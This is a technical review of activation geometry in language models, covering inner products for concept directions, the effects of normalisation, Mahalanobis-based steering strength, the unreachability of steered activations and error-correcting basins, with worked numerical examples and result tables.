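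Lengthening an activation doesn't change its composition. If its cosine with the concept direction is 0.7, that direction accounts for 49% of the squared length, whether the activation is long or short. Normalisation also removes the difference in length before the next block processes the activation. But lengthening does make the activation larger relative to the additions that later blocks make. Multiplying its length by 1.2 has the same effect on the predictions as leaving it alone and shrinking every later addition by a sixth.

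This has two possible explanations. Extra length may keep later additions from outweighing useful information about the context, which is close to the capacity hypothesis. Or the later additions may be harmful because strong steering gives the blocks inputs unlike those in their training, and extra length limits the harm by weakening their response. Both explanations fit the finding that extra length helps at high targets and slightly hurts at the lowest. To test which is right, researchers could keep the steered activation but have later blocks compute their additions from the unsteered one. If perplexity fell sharply, the blocks' response to unusual inputs would be the likelier cause.

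### Cosine, distance and strength

The probe results support using cosine similarity to detect a concept, since ignoring length barely worsened detection. They don't show that the ordinary dot product gives the right angles. Activations that point the same way still do after normalisation, but its learned weights stretch some entries more than others, which changes the angles between activations that point in different directions.

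Euclidean distance is harder to interpret because it combines turning and lengthening in one number. Moving (3, 4) to (8, 4) covers a distance of 5 and halves the angle to s. Moving it to (6, 8) covers the same distance without turning it. The next block's input would change only in the first case.

Minimising distance can also favour the wrong length. The shortest step that gives (3, 4) a cosine of 0.89 ends at (4, 2), which reduces the activation's length by about a tenth, from 5 to 4.47. Rotation at constant length moves the activation slightly further, 2.30 compared with 2.24, and matched addition moves it further still. In Aparin and Gaintseva's experiment, a reduction in length of about a tenth gave the highest perplexity at every target from 0.3 upwards.

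A single strength coefficient doesn't show these differences, so Aparin and Gaintseva propose setting the angle and the length separately. Reporting both would also make additive methods easier to compare, even those that use a fixed vector.

Two steered activations can have the same length and the same cosine with the concept but still differ in how well the model predicts text. In a further test, Aparin and Gaintseva kept both values fixed and turned the rest of the activation by about 11 degrees. Perplexity rose by 22–23% on average, and by 32–43% when they turned it towards directions in which activations vary most.

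## Does a language model single out one way of measuring angles?

The previous section computed all its angles using the dot product on the numbers as the model stores them. Park and colleagues argued in 2023 that training gives no reason to prefer these angles, because we can change them without changing any prediction. Their argument concerns the last layer, where the model takes the dot product of the final activation λ with each token's unembedding vector γ.

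### Changing the angles without changing the predictions

In the toy model from the first section, "queen" has the unembedding vector γ₁ = (1, 0), "king" has γ₂ = (1, 1), and the last activation is λ = (2, 1). The scores are 2 for "queen" and 3 for "king". Now multiply both unembedding vectors by the matrix

A = [[1, −1], [0, 1]]

which subtracts the second entry from the first. "Queen" stays at (1, 0) and "king" moves to (0, 1). To compensate, multiply the activation by the inverse transpose of A, which adds the first entry to the second and gives (2, 3). The scores are still 2 and 3, so softmax produces the same probabilities. But the cosine similarity between the two unembedding vectors has fallen from 0.71 to 0.

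The same trick works for any matrix that has an inverse, because the two changes cancel:

(A⁻ᵀλ)·(Aγ) = λ·(A⁻¹Aγ) = λ·γ

We can also add one constant vector to every unembedding vector, since this changes every score by the same amount and softmax depends only on the differences between scores. The training objective depends on these vectors only through the probabilities, so it has the same value for every version. By choosing A, we can give two concept directions any angle we like, unless they are parallel, in which case they stay parallel.

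### An inner product built from independent concepts

Park and colleagues therefore look for a principle outside the training objective. They call two concepts causally separable if each can vary freely while the other stays fixed. Language and gender are causally separable, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations of English or French with male or female. English-to-French and English-to-Russian aren't, because both change a word's language. They define a causal inner product as one that puts the directions of causally separable concepts at right angles.

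A four-word vocabulary shows why this is useful. Let "king" have the vector (0, 0), "queen" (1, 0), "King" (1, 1) and "Queen" (2, 1). The step for gender is g = (1, 0) and the step for capitalisation is c = (1, 1). Adding g to the last activation raises the log-odds of "queen" over "king" by g·g = 1, but it also raises the log-odds of "King" over "king" by g·c = 1. Adding (1, −1) instead raises the first by 1 and does not change the second.

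A causal inner product is a rule for turning g into a positive multiple of (1, −1). Park and colleagues prove that any such inner product converts the direction that measures a concept into the direction that changes it without affecting separable concepts. Steering with a probe requires this conversion, because a probe is a function and steering needs a step. The proof assumes that every concept has enough other concepts separable from it to span the whole space together with it, which in LLaMA-2 would take 4,095 of them.

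Nobody has a list that long, so Park and colleagues estimate the inner product from the vocabulary. They assume that if we pick a token at random, with every token equally likely, its value on one concept is unrelated to its value on a separable one. Learning that a random word is French, for instance, tells us little about whether it refers to a woman. (In running text it might, if French texts were mostly about men. That is why they draw from the vocabulary.)

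To derive the formula, write the inner product as ⟨x, y⟩ = x·My, where M is the matrix we want. Take as many mutually separable concepts as the space has dimensions, scale their directions to length one under this inner product, and make them the columns of a matrix G. Because the columns are at right angles,

GᵀMG = I, and so M⁻¹ = GGᵀ

The steering vectors are the columns of MG. By the assumption about random tokens, the tokens' scores on these vectors are uncorrelated, so their covariance matrix is diagonal. Call it D⁻¹:

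GᵀM Cov(γ) MG = D⁻¹, and so Cov(γ) = GD⁻¹Gᵀ

If D is the identity matrix, Cov(γ) equals GGᵀ, which is M⁻¹. This gives the inner product that Park and colleagues use:

⟨x, y⟩ = x·Cov(γ)⁻¹y

In the four-word vocabulary, the covariance matrix is [[0.5, 0.25], [0.25, 0.25]] and its inverse is [[4, −4], [−4, 8]]. Under the inner product defined by this inverse, g and c are at right angles, and multiplying g by the inverse gives (4, −4), which points in the direction we wanted. The angle between two concepts also no longer depends on the choice of coordinates, because if we multiply every unembedding vector by A, the covariance matrix changes in a way that exactly cancels the effect.

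Park and colleagues say they have no principle for choosing D, which contains one free number for each dimension (4,096 in LLaMA-2). Setting D to the identity is convenient because we can then compute M without first finding any concepts. Under their assumption, separable concepts are at right angles whatever D is, but D determines their relative lengths and therefore the angles between mixtures of them. For example, the step from "king" to "Queen" is g + c. Its cosine with g is 0.71 if the inner product gives g and c equal lengths, and 0.45 if it makes c twice as long as g. The formula is therefore better suited to deciding whether two concepts are at right angles than to measuring how similar two related concepts are.

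### Tests on LLaMA-2

Park and colleagues tested the formula on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 with 27 concepts. Most were relations from a standard collection of analogies, such as singular to plural. The rest were four pairs of languages and a step from common words to rarer synonyms. Each concept had between 4 and 63 pairs of single-token words.

Park and colleagues found a consistent direction for 26 of these concepts. They projected the step for each left-out word pair onto the average step of the other pairs, and compared the results with those for 100,000 random pairs. The exception was the step from a thing to its part, which had a list of 13 pairs such as "bus" and "seats". These pairs may have no common step, since a bus has many parts and the list names only one.

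Next they computed the inner products between all the concepts. Most were close to zero. The larger ones were mainly within groups of related concepts, such as the ten about verbs and the four about languages. Capitalisation also had larger inner products with every language pair except French and Spanish. Park and colleagues suggest this is because French and Spanish have similar rules for capital letters, while German capitalises all nouns.

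The steering test used 15 prompts for which the model's most likely next token was "king". It added the gender direction, multiplied by Cov(γ)⁻¹, to the last activation at strengths up to 0.4. After "Long live the", "Queen" and "queen" became more likely than "king" at a strength of 0.1. At 0.3, "king" had dropped out of the top five, which were "queen", "Queen", "lady", "woman" and "women". The log-odds of "King" over "king" hardly changed. Other prompts gave less tidy results. After "In a monarchy, the ruler is usually a", the most likely token at 0.4 was "woman", followed by "queen".

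This test adds less to the evidence than it seems to. At the last layer, adding a vector shifts the log-odds of "King" over "king" by the same amount whatever the prompt, so testing 15 prompts is no more informative than testing one. A small effect on capitalisation is also nearly equivalent to a small inner product between gender and capitalisation. Park and colleagues didn't repeat the test with the unconverted gender direction, so we don't know how much the conversion improved the steering.

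They compared the two inner products directly. In LLaMA-2, to their surprise, the plain dot product also put most separable concepts roughly at right angles. It did worse than the causal inner product on some concepts, and gave the common-to-rare step a large overlap with many unrelated ones. In Gemma-2B, a small Google model, only the causal inner product captured the relations between concepts.

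Park and colleagues suggest that the way LLaMA-2 was initialised or trained may have spread its unembedding vectors about equally in all directions. The covariance matrix of these vectors would then be close to a multiple of the identity, and the two inner products would nearly agree. Jiang and colleagues offer another possible reason. The vector that changes a concept must have a large dot product with the vector that measures it, which tends to make both vectors long. The dot product between vectors for two unrelated concepts must usually stay small, and long vectors can have a small dot product only if they are nearly perpendicular.

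### Would random vectors pass the same test?

Finding that two concepts are at right angles under the causal inner product tells us little if almost any two directions are. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* (Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) makes this objection to the 2023 paper and to its sequel, *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2025). The sequel extended the method to concepts without a natural opposite, such as "animal". Its theory predicts that the step from "animal" to "mammal" is at right angles to the vector for "animal", and it reported this pattern in Gemma-2B.

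Golechha and colleagues ran the same code on categories that shouldn't have produced right angles. One set consisted of emotions, and another had five categories of unrelated words, one of which included "toaster", "penguin" and "submarine". Both sets produced similar right angles, as did random unembedding vectors that had never been trained. Words for joy were scattered around zero on the axis for sadness, although we might expect opposites to have negative values.

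They trace this to whitening, which rescales vectors so that their covariance matrix is the identity. Using the causal inner product is equivalent to whitening the unembedding vectors and then taking dot products. If a vocabulary had no more tokens than the space has dimensions, whitening could make all of its vectors perpendicular. Any classification would then pass the test. For example, we could call the letters a to c "bleggs" and d to f "rubes", and find all the predicted right angles.

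Real vocabularies are larger than this, but high dimensions have a similar effect. The cosine similarity between two random directions in d dimensions averages 0, with a standard deviation of 1/√d, which is about 0.016 for LLaMA-2. Golechha and colleagues argue that the inner products between separable concepts are evidence of what the model has learned only if they are clearly smaller than this baseline.

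The objection seriously weakens the evidence from right angles. This includes the comparison in Gemma, where whitening would have moved the concepts' vectors closer to right angles whether or not the model represented the concepts as independent. The objection doesn't affect the argument about changing coordinates, which relies on algebra, or the test with left-out word pairs. If the vectors were random, we wouldn't expect the step from "actor" to "actress" to resemble the average of other male-to-female steps.

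The pairs of concepts that aren't at right angles are more informative, but some of them overlap because of how they are defined. Suppose the vectors for English, French and German words were perpendicular and equally long. The steps from English to French and from French to German would still have a cosine of −0.5, because French is the end of one and the start of the other. This could partly explain the block of related languages in Park and colleagues' results.

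In *When Language Representations Interact*, Marinov, Sharma and colleagues (2026) accept that whitening can produce right angles and study the exceptions. They computed the steps between all 28 pairs of eight Germanic and Romance languages in models from the Qwen, Mistral and Llama families. Most steps with no language in common were close to perpendicular, and the exceptions tended to reflect how closely the languages are related. For example, French and Spanish texts also differed along the step from Italian to Portuguese.

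These exceptions are better evidence of learned structure than the right angles are. But related languages share spellings, so the same token can appear in the word lists for two languages and make their steps overlap. Repeating the calculation with the same lists and random unembedding vectors would show how much overlap the shared tokens cause. Marinov and colleagues also found that adding the steering vectors shifted the log-odds for many concepts but gave only limited control over the generated text.

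Park and colleagues do not appear to have published a direct reply. But their conference slides for the sequel show the cosines between concept vectors beside those between shuffled vectors, and compare both with distances in WordNet, a database that arranges English words by category. This control can test whether similar concepts have similar vectors, but it can't show that right angles are special.

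The structure could also be real without the model treating categories specially. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) attributes it to which words tend to occur together. The study takes trees of 15 concepts from WordNet, predicts the inner products between the concepts, and compares the predictions with Gemma's unembedding vectors and with word2vec, a much simpler set of word vectors, using shuffled labels as a baseline. On this account, a model needs no separate mechanism for representing "mammal" as a kind of "animal".

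### Saying which changes don't count

The argument about coordinates would apply to any claim about angles, so we would benefit from a general rule for which claims still hold despite it. Yao and colleagues propose that every claim about linear representations should specify which transformations count as mere redescriptions. Mathematicians call such a collection of transformations a group, and the way it changes the vectors a group action. A claim must also name the object it is about, the procedure that produces the object and the property the object is supposed to have. If we redescribe the activations, the procedure should produce the redescribed object, which should still have the property.

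The table shows what survives under three choices, each more permissive than the one before.

| Redescriptions allowed | What still has a definite value |
|---|---|
| Rotations, reflections and shifts | Distances, lengths of steps, angles between steps |
| The same, plus rescaling everything by one factor | Angles between steps, which of two activations is nearer |
| Any invertible linear map, plus shifts | Whether steps are parallel, how many dimensions they span |

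The claim that "man" to "woman" is parallel to "king" to "queen" stays true under all three groups of changes, but only the first two preserve a cosine of 0.2 between two steering vectors. A researcher who makes a claim about the cosine is therefore assuming more about the model, and Yao and colleagues want that assumption stated. They argue that a claim's strength depends on the largest group of changes under which it stays true.

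Researchers can't choose the first row just to avoid committing themselves. If the model's architecture allows a change that leaves every output the same, a claim about what the model computes must remain true after that change. Attention heads provide the clearest example. Each head computes a query vector for the current token and a key vector for each earlier token, and their dot products determine how much the head draws from each position. As with unembedding vectors and activations, we can multiply all the keys by A and the queries by its inverse transpose, which can change the angles between keys without changing these dot products.

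We can make this change in a real model, because separate weight matrices produce the queries and keys and can absorb A and its inverse transpose without affecting the rest of the network. Many current models rotate queries and keys according to their positions in the text, which restricts the choice of A. But Yao and colleagues show that we can still rescale different pairs of entries by different amounts, which is enough to change the cosines.

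This has practical consequences for KeyDiff, a method that saves memory by discarding stored keys according to their cosine similarity. Two versions of a model that compute exactly the same outputs could discard different tokens. Yao and colleagues suggest measuring the distance between two keys by the average squared change in the dot product with a query when one key replaces the other:

d(k₁, k₂)² = (k₁ − k₂)·Ω(k₁ − k₂)

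Ω is the average of qqᵀ over the queries q that the model produces. Changing the coordinates changes Ω and the keys in ways that cancel, so the distance stays the same. Like the causal inner product, this distance gets its scale from data instead of from the stored numbers. It also has a direct interpretation, because it measures an effect on something the model computes.

Yao and colleagues leave the dispute between Park and Golechha open, but say that stating the geometry makes it a precise question of which inner product supports the claim that concepts are at right angles.

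### Normalisation and Euclidean length

One could reply to Park and colleagues that a real transformer has less freedom than their argument assumes. Their proof applies an arbitrary invertible matrix to the last activation. But a network computes that activation, so building the transformed model would require changing the weights to produce the new one. The matrices that read from the residual stream and write to it could absorb such a change. The normalisation steps generally couldn't, because they divide each activation by a quantity proportional to its Euclidean length.

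Suppose we double the first entry of every activation and halve the matching weights wherever a later block reads it. Without normalisation, the model's output would stay the same. With RMSNorm, the activation (3, 4) becomes (6, 4), and RMSNorm divides it by its root mean square, which has risen from 3.54 to 5.10, so the next block receives an input that is 31% too small. For (4, 3), which becomes (8, 3), the input is 41% too small. No single adjustment to the weights can correct both.

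Rotations and reflections don't cause this problem, since they preserve every activation's length. Once we move RMSNorm's learned weights into the neighbouring matrices, we can rotate the whole residual stream and adjust every matrix that touches it without changing the function the model computes. *ARO* (2026), a paper on training methods, describes this as an exact symmetry. LayerNorm, an older kind of normalisation, also subtracts the average of the entries, which interferes with most rotations. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) shows how to move this subtraction into the neighbouring matrices too, after which the same symmetry holds.

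The freedom is smaller still if the learned weights are left in place. Sweeney (2026) proves in *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* that, if those weights differ enough between entries, the only rotations and reflections left are those that reorder the entries and flip their signs. Sweeney applied random changes of this kind to several models, including versions of Llama and Qwen, and no token score changed by more than about 0.0001. Flipping signs independently in GPT-2, whose LayerNorm doesn't allow it, changed the scores by as much as 106. When Sweeney transformed steering vectors along with the model, their effects stayed the same, although their ten largest entries were in entirely different positions.

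All of these permitted changes preserve the dot product between activations, so Euclidean angles in the residual stream are the same in every version of the model that these symmetries can produce. Park and colleagues' argument therefore doesn't apply to the middle layers, where most steering happens. This is an inference from the symmetry results, and none of the papers that prove them presents it as a reply to Park and colleagues.

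It doesn't single out one set of angles between unembedding vectors, though. Just before scoring the tokens, the model multiplies each entry of the normalised activation by a learned weight. We can halve the weight for the second entry and double the second entry of every unembedding vector. In the toy model, the activation (2, 1) becomes (2, 0.5), "king" becomes (1, 2) and "queen" stays at (1, 0). The scores are still 3 and 2, but the cosine between the two words' vectors falls from 0.71 to 0.45. We can make this change in an ordinary transformer unless it uses the same vectors for reading tokens as for predicting them, as Gemma does.

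The same freedom is behind a dispute about recommendation systems. Steck and colleagues argued that cosines between learned vectors can be arbitrary. *In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (2026) replies that the freedom disappears if training keeps all the vectors at length one. That is a good defence of using cosines in models trained this way, but the language models discussed here don't fix the length of their unembedding vectors.

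Even in the residual stream, where the angle between two activations has a definite value, that value isn't necessarily meaningful. Normalisation uses the length of one activation at a time and doesn't compare directions, so it doesn't by itself lead the network to place similar meanings at small angles. The dot product is also not the only inner product that rotation leaves unchanged. An inner product built from a covariance matrix keeps its values too, because the matrix rotates along with the vectors.

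In *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks*, Hu, Cao and colleagues (2026) propose another candidate, an inner product derived from a model's activations, for breaking activations down into basic units. They prove that if each activation combines at most K units, the units remain distinguishable as long as the inner product between any two is smaller than 1/(2K − 1) in absolute value. For K = 3 the limit is 0.2. The same units could meet this condition under one inner product and fail it under another, and an inner product that pushes all vectors towards right angles would make the condition easier to meet. The controls that Golechha and colleagues used would be valuable here too.

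The best way to choose between inner products is to test which one better predicts what the model does. The dot product has had some success by this standard, since plain cosines predicted the side effects of steering in Kozlowski and colleagues' experiments on Gemma 3. This is consistent with its failure in Gemma-2B, where Park and colleagues used different concepts and looked at right angles instead of side effects. For steering in the middle layers, a fair test would compute the cosines between many steering vectors under each inner product, then check which cosines better predict how much steering towards one concept changes the others.

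## How far can an activation be moved before it leaves its normal range?

The Euclidean length of a step doesn't depend on where it starts or which way it points. But activations aren't spread evenly through their space. Their average lies far from zero, they vary much more in some directions than in others, and a few entries are far larger than the rest. A short step can therefore take an activation outside the range the model normally produces, even when a much longer step in another direction would not.

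### An uneven cloud

*All Bark and No Bite* (Timkey and van Schijndel, 2021) measured the cosine similarity between the activations of 500,000 random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia articles in four older transformers. The average would be about 0 if the activations pointed evenly in all directions. In the second-last layer of XLNet, a model from 2019, it was 0.98, and one of the 768 entries in each activation accounted for over 99% of that. In the final layer, the dominant entry averaged 180, while the others averaged −0.08 with a standard deviation of 0.77.

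Subtracting the average activation can change the cosine between two activations, but not their Euclidean distance. For example, (100, 1) and (100, −1) have a cosine of 0.9998, although their second entries are opposites. If the average activation is (100, 0), subtracting it leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which have a cosine of −1. The distance is 2 before and after, because subtracting the same vector from both points doesn't change the difference between them.

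Uneven variance is a separate problem for Euclidean distance, because entries that vary more contribute more to it. Suppose activations have two entries, with standard deviations of 10 and 1. The average squared distance between two random activations is then 2 × (100 + 1) = 202, of which the first entry contributes 200. Two activations are therefore close if their first entries are similar, whatever that entry represents. Timkey and van Schijndel found that single entries can dominate in real models too. When they removed one entry from BERT's second-last layer, the new cosines explained only 5% of the variation in the old ones. Their tests with Euclidean distance gave similar results.

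They then set entries to zero one at a time and measured the change in the model's predictions with KL divergence. The entries that dominated cosine similarity didn't dominate the predictions. Standardising the activations, by subtracting each entry's average and dividing by its standard deviation, brought cosines closer to human judgements of word similarity.

The outliers can still be useful to the model. *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (2026) studied entries that reach 1,000 to 10,000 times the typical size in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama. Holding the three largest entries at zero or at their median made all three models worse at predicting text, though the test used only eight sequences. *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025) traces outliers in the last layer to a tendency to predict frequent words. Researchers can rescale such entries when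 they compare activations, but deleting them from a running model is risky.

Extreme entries also make steering less effective. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) reports that normalisation turns activations with these entries into nearly constant inputs for the next block. For example, RMSNorm without its learned weights turns (3000, 3, 4) into about (1.73, 0.002, 0.002). Adding 5 to the second entry before normalisation more than doubles that entry, but the next block's input only changes to about (1.73, 0.005, 0.002).

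### What mean-centring repairs

The offset from zero causes trouble when researchers have texts that show a behaviour but no contrasting texts. Fantasy stories, for instance, have no obvious opposite. In *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring*, Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues (2023) describe each activation as αf + b plus noise, where f is the behaviour's vector and b is an offset that all activations share. Averaging over many fantasy stories removes most of the noise and leaves b plus a multiple of f. Steering with this average would add a large amount of b, which has nothing to do with fantasy. They therefore subtract the average activation over a sample of general training text, which is roughly b.

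In GPT-2-XL without centring, the vectors for fantasy, science fiction and sport all best matched the same five tokens, including "unthinkable" and "enormous". With centring, the best matches for fantasy included "enchanted" and "mystical", and those for sport included "victorious" and "triumph". In GPT-J, an older model with 6 billion parameters, centring raised average accuracy on six simple tasks from 29.2% to 45.7% at layer 15. Most of the gain came from naming capitals and translating English into French. Centring didn't help at every layer, and the strength of the offset didn't seem to predict where it would help.

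A difference in means doesn't need centring, because the shared offset b is part of both averages and cancels. Centring doesn't correct the uneven spread of activations, and it changes what a cosine describes. RMSNorm rescales each activation using its length from zero, so the angle between two centred activations isn't the angle between the inputs that the next block receives.

### Counting in standard deviations

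Mahalanobis distance corrects for uneven spread. When the entries are uncorrelated, it divides each difference by that entry's standard deviation and then computes a Euclidean length. With standard deviations of 10 and 1, the steps (5, 0), (3, 4) and (0, 5) all have a Euclidean length of 5, but their Mahalanobis lengths are 0.5, √(0.3² + 4²) ≈ 4.01 and 5.

The general formula also handles correlated entries. With μ for the average activation and Σ for the covariance matrix, the distance of h from the average is

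d(h, μ) = √((h − μ)·Σ⁻¹(h − μ))

In the earlier LEACE example, the entries had variances of 2 and 1 and a covariance of −1. The displacements (1, 1) and (1, −1) have the same Euclidean length, but their Mahalanobis lengths are 2.24 and 1. The two entries tend to move in opposite directions, so (1, −1) is the more typical change.

Mahalanobis distance is the same as Euclidean distance measured after whitening the activations, as *Training-Free Policy Violation Detection via Activation-Space Whitening in LLMs* (2025) shows. The causal inner product uses the same formula with the covariance of the unembedding vectors. Here the covariance comes from activations at the layer of interest, so the distance measures how unusual a displacement is, not how much it changes the output.

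The activations within a given Mahalanobis distance of the average lie inside an ellipsoid. In *Genesis Steering*, Bodin, Aubinais and colleagues (2026) assume that activations at the same Mahalanobis distance are equally common. They also assume that a flat boundary, at right angles to one of the ellipsoid's axes, separates two behaviours, such as refusing and complying. They prove that the difference in means then points along that axis, which is the shortest Euclidean route across the boundary. It is also the shortest Mahalanobis route, because rescaling an axis doesn't change its direction. If the boundary is tilted relative to the axes, the shortest Euclidean and Mahalanobis routes generally differ.

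With thousands of dimensions, moving an activation far in one direction can barely change its total distance from the average. If activations had a bell-shaped distribution in 4,096 dimensions, a typical one would be about 64 standard deviations from the average, because its 4,096 squared deviations would average about 1 and 64 is the square root of their sum. Moving it 5 standard deviations in a direction where it had been average would raise the distance only to about 64.2, well within the usual variation. In 10 dimensions, the same move would raise the distance from about 3.2 to 5.9, while 95% of activations would lie within 4.3.

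### In-Distribution Steering

*In-Distribution Steering* (Vogels, Wong and colleagues, 2025) uses Mahalanobis distance to choose a steering strength for each activation. The method steers as strongly as possible while keeping the activation within the range of those that already show the desired behaviour.

They first sort prompts into positive examples, where the unsteered model shows the behaviour, and negative examples, where it doesn't, and record the last token's activation at each layer. The steering vector v is the difference between the two groups' mean activations. They then use principal component analysis to find the directions of greatest variance, and keep enough of these to cover 40% of the variance. Within this smaller space, they measure how far the positive examples lie from their average and set the limit ε at the 95th percentile of these distances.

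The calculation is easier to follow with Euclidean distance. If μ⁺ is the average positive activation, the steered activation has to satisfy

|h + αv − μ⁺|² ≤ ε²

Expanding the square gives aα² + bα + c ≤ 0, where a = |v|², b = 2v·(h − μ⁺) and c = |h − μ⁺|² − ε². The largest strength allowed is

α = (−b + √(b² − 4ac))/(2a)

If b² − 4ac is negative, no strength brings the activation within the limit, so the method uses α = −b/(2a), which brings it as close as possible.

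If an activation is h = (3, 4), the steering direction is v = (1, 0), the average is μ⁺ = (8, 1) and the allowed distance from the average is ε = 5, then b = −10, c = 9 and the steering strength is α = 9. This moves h to (12, 4), which is exactly 5 from the average. An activation at (3, 7) can't get closer than 6 to the average by moving along v, so it receives a strength of 5, which moves it to the closest point, (8, 7).

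The same formula applies to the Mahalanobis version once h, v and μ⁺ are in units of the positive group's spread. If that group has a bell-shaped distribution with standard deviations of 1 and 3, 95% of it lies within 2.45 deviations of its average. The strength for (3, 4) is then 7.2 instead of 9. The Euclidean limit would have left the first entry 4 deviations above its average. Both versions move an activation to the far edge of the target region, even if it starts at the centre.

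Vogels and colleagues steered only at layers where v separated the positive and negative examples well. They compared their method with contrastive activation addition at two fixed strengths and with MERA, a 2025 method that moves an activation the shortest distance needed to raise its projection onto v to a set target. The table averages their results over six Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. The control score is the share of wrong answers that steering corrects or, if steering lowers accuracy overall, the share of right answers lost, written as a negative number.

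| Method | Control, single-token answers | Control, longer text | Perplexity, longer text |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-Distribution Steering | 0.38 | 0.55 | 4.7 |
| MERA | 0.32 | 0.18 | 7.7 |
| Fixed addition, strength 1.5 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 4.6 |
| Fixed addition, strength 1 | 0.15 | 0.32 | 4.3 |

In-Distribution Steering gave the most control with a small increase in perplexity. MERA failed mainly on a dataset about refusals, where the 8-billion-parameter Llama's perplexity reached 27.5, compared with 5.4 for In-Distribution Steering. Vogels and colleagues calibrated MERA's target on a dataset of spam messages, so a target suited to each task might have worked better. Tuning the fixed strength for each task might also have narrowed the gap.

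The gain in this comparison could come from adapting the strength to each input rather than from using Mahalanobis distance, because Vogels and colleagues derive the Euclidean version but report no results for it. In Gemma-2-2B, loosening the limit slightly improved control, which suggests that the 95th percentile isn't a natural boundary. The limit also ignores the directions that hold the other 60% of the variance, so v could push an activation far out of range in those directions.

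### Could a prompt have produced the steered activation?

An activation can lie well inside the normal range even if no prompt could produce it. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that steering almost surely produces activations that no prompt could.

A model has a finite vocabulary and a limit on prompt length, so it can receive only a finite number of prompts. The activations these prompts produce are separate points in a continuous space, like whole numbers on a line. If we move one of these points by a random amount in a random direction, the probability of landing on another is zero.

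Researchers calculate steering vectors from the model's own activations rather than choosing them at random, so the proof treats the squared distance between a steered activation and the natural activation for some other prompt as a function of the model's weights. If the feed-forward blocks use suitably smooth functions, this distance is real-analytic, meaning that a power series describes it around every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights with no volume. Mishra and colleagues construct weights for which the distance isn't zero, which rules out the first possibility. If a model's initial weights come from a continuous random distribution, the steered activation therefore has probability zero of exactly matching the natural one. An earlier proof about unsteered activations supports extending this result to models after a finite amount of training.

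For a difference in means, the proof requires at least two prompts in each group, some variation in their lengths, and no position where all the prompts in a group have the same token. Chat prompts usually break the last condition, read literally, because they begin with the same marker, though the argument could probably be adapted. Another theorem shows that if a vector is chosen to force a match at one token, the activations almost surely differ at the next. The theorems assume exact arithmetic and don't cover quantisation, which stores numbers with fewer digits and could make different activations coincide.

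An unreachable activation isn't necessarily harmful. The theorem concerns exact equality, so it applies to a steering strength of one millionth as much as to a strength of 10, although the first would almost never change the text and the second might ruin it. Conversely, a prompt of random characters produces reachable activations but need not lead to sensible text. Mishra and colleagues consider it common to infer that if steering can produce a behaviour, some prompt must produce the same internal state. The theorem rules out that inference, but they leave open how close a prompt could come.

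Mishra and colleagues tried to recover prompts from natural and steered activations, using three models with about 1 billion parameters or fewer, two steering vectors and ten prompts for each vector. They used an algorithm called SipIt, which tries every token in the vocabulary at each position and keeps the one whose activation matches. SipIt recovered the prompts from natural activations but failed at the first token when given steered ones. When they instead took the token with the nearest activation at each position, they mostly got the original prompt back, even at high steering strengths. Without steering, that prompt produced the original behaviour, so the nearest natural activations came from a prompt that didn't produce the steered behaviour. The search covered only prompts of the same length.

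They also placed up to 64 examples of the steered behaviour before the prompt. With 32 or more examples, the Llama model often behaved as if steered, but its activations were further from the steered activations than the plain prompt's activations were. Two sets of activations can therefore produce similar behaviour without being close together.

### Basins that correct small displacements

Steered text often stays coherent, which needs explaining if steering always produces activations the model has never computed from text. Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, propose that later layers correct small displacements. In their account, natural activations lie in basins, regions where the layers draw nearby points together.

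To map the basins, they draw a circle through an activation h, centred on zero. With u for a unit vector at right angles to h, the points on the circle are

γ(θ) = cos θ × h + sin θ × |h|u

Finlayson and colleagues passed these points through several layers of Llama, OLMo and Qwen models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and measured speed, the distance the output moves per unit of angle. When speed is low, turning the activation slightly makes little difference to the output. High speed means that the layers pull neighbouring points apart. In some experiments they removed the preceding text to isolate the effect of the feed-forward blocks.

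Speed was low near natural activations and peaked about 90° away on either side. On a circle through two natural activations, it was low near each of them and higher in between.

As a control, Finlayson and colleagues drew artificial activations from a bell-shaped distribution with the same average and covariance as natural ones, so Mahalanobis distance would count them as normal. Yet pairs of them generally shared a basin. The height of the ridge between two activations distinguished natural pairs from artificial ones with a score of 0.94 to 0.98 across the three models, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Artificial activations also tended to shrink as they passed through the layers, while natural ones grew moderately. After more layers, the artificial ones grew at closer to the natural rate, as we would expect if the network were correcting them. An ellipse based on the average and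 covariance therefore misses much of what distinguishes natural activations.

The basins also seem to correspond to behaviour. In an instruction-trained Llama 3 model, Finlayson and colleagues found one basin for refusing and another for complying. In their example, moving only the first response token's activation into the refusal basin made the model refuse to explain why the sky is blue. The activations of later tokens tended to fall into the same basin without further steering.

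In a larger test, they steered a Llama model from English to Chinese. The steering vector was the average activation for Chinese Wikipedia minus the average for English Wikipedia at layer 16. Maps of the surrounding region showed separate basins for English, Chinese and Greek, with English covering the largest area. For each token, their adaptive method sets the steering strength to bring the activation to the point of lowest speed in the neighbouring basin. If the only other basin lies in the opposite direction, which often means the output is already Chinese, the method doesn't steer.

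They compared this with the plain difference in means, a fixed strength tuned on 1,000 tokens, and the best strength for each token, found by checking the results. The table shows the model's top prediction for 10,000 tokens from Wikipedia and 10,000 from other websites. The remaining predictions, such as punctuation, belonged to no particular language.

| Strength | Not Chinese, Wikipedia | Not Chinese, other sites | Chinese, Wikipedia | Chinese, other sites |
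|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain difference in means | 17.2% | 18.7% | 59.2% | 58.6% |
| Fixed, tuned | 11.2% | 8.2% | 68.1% | 74.8% |
| Adaptive | 10.6% | 6.6% | 69.1% | 77.9% |
| Best for each token | 4.4% | 3.9% | 79.1% | 82.4% |

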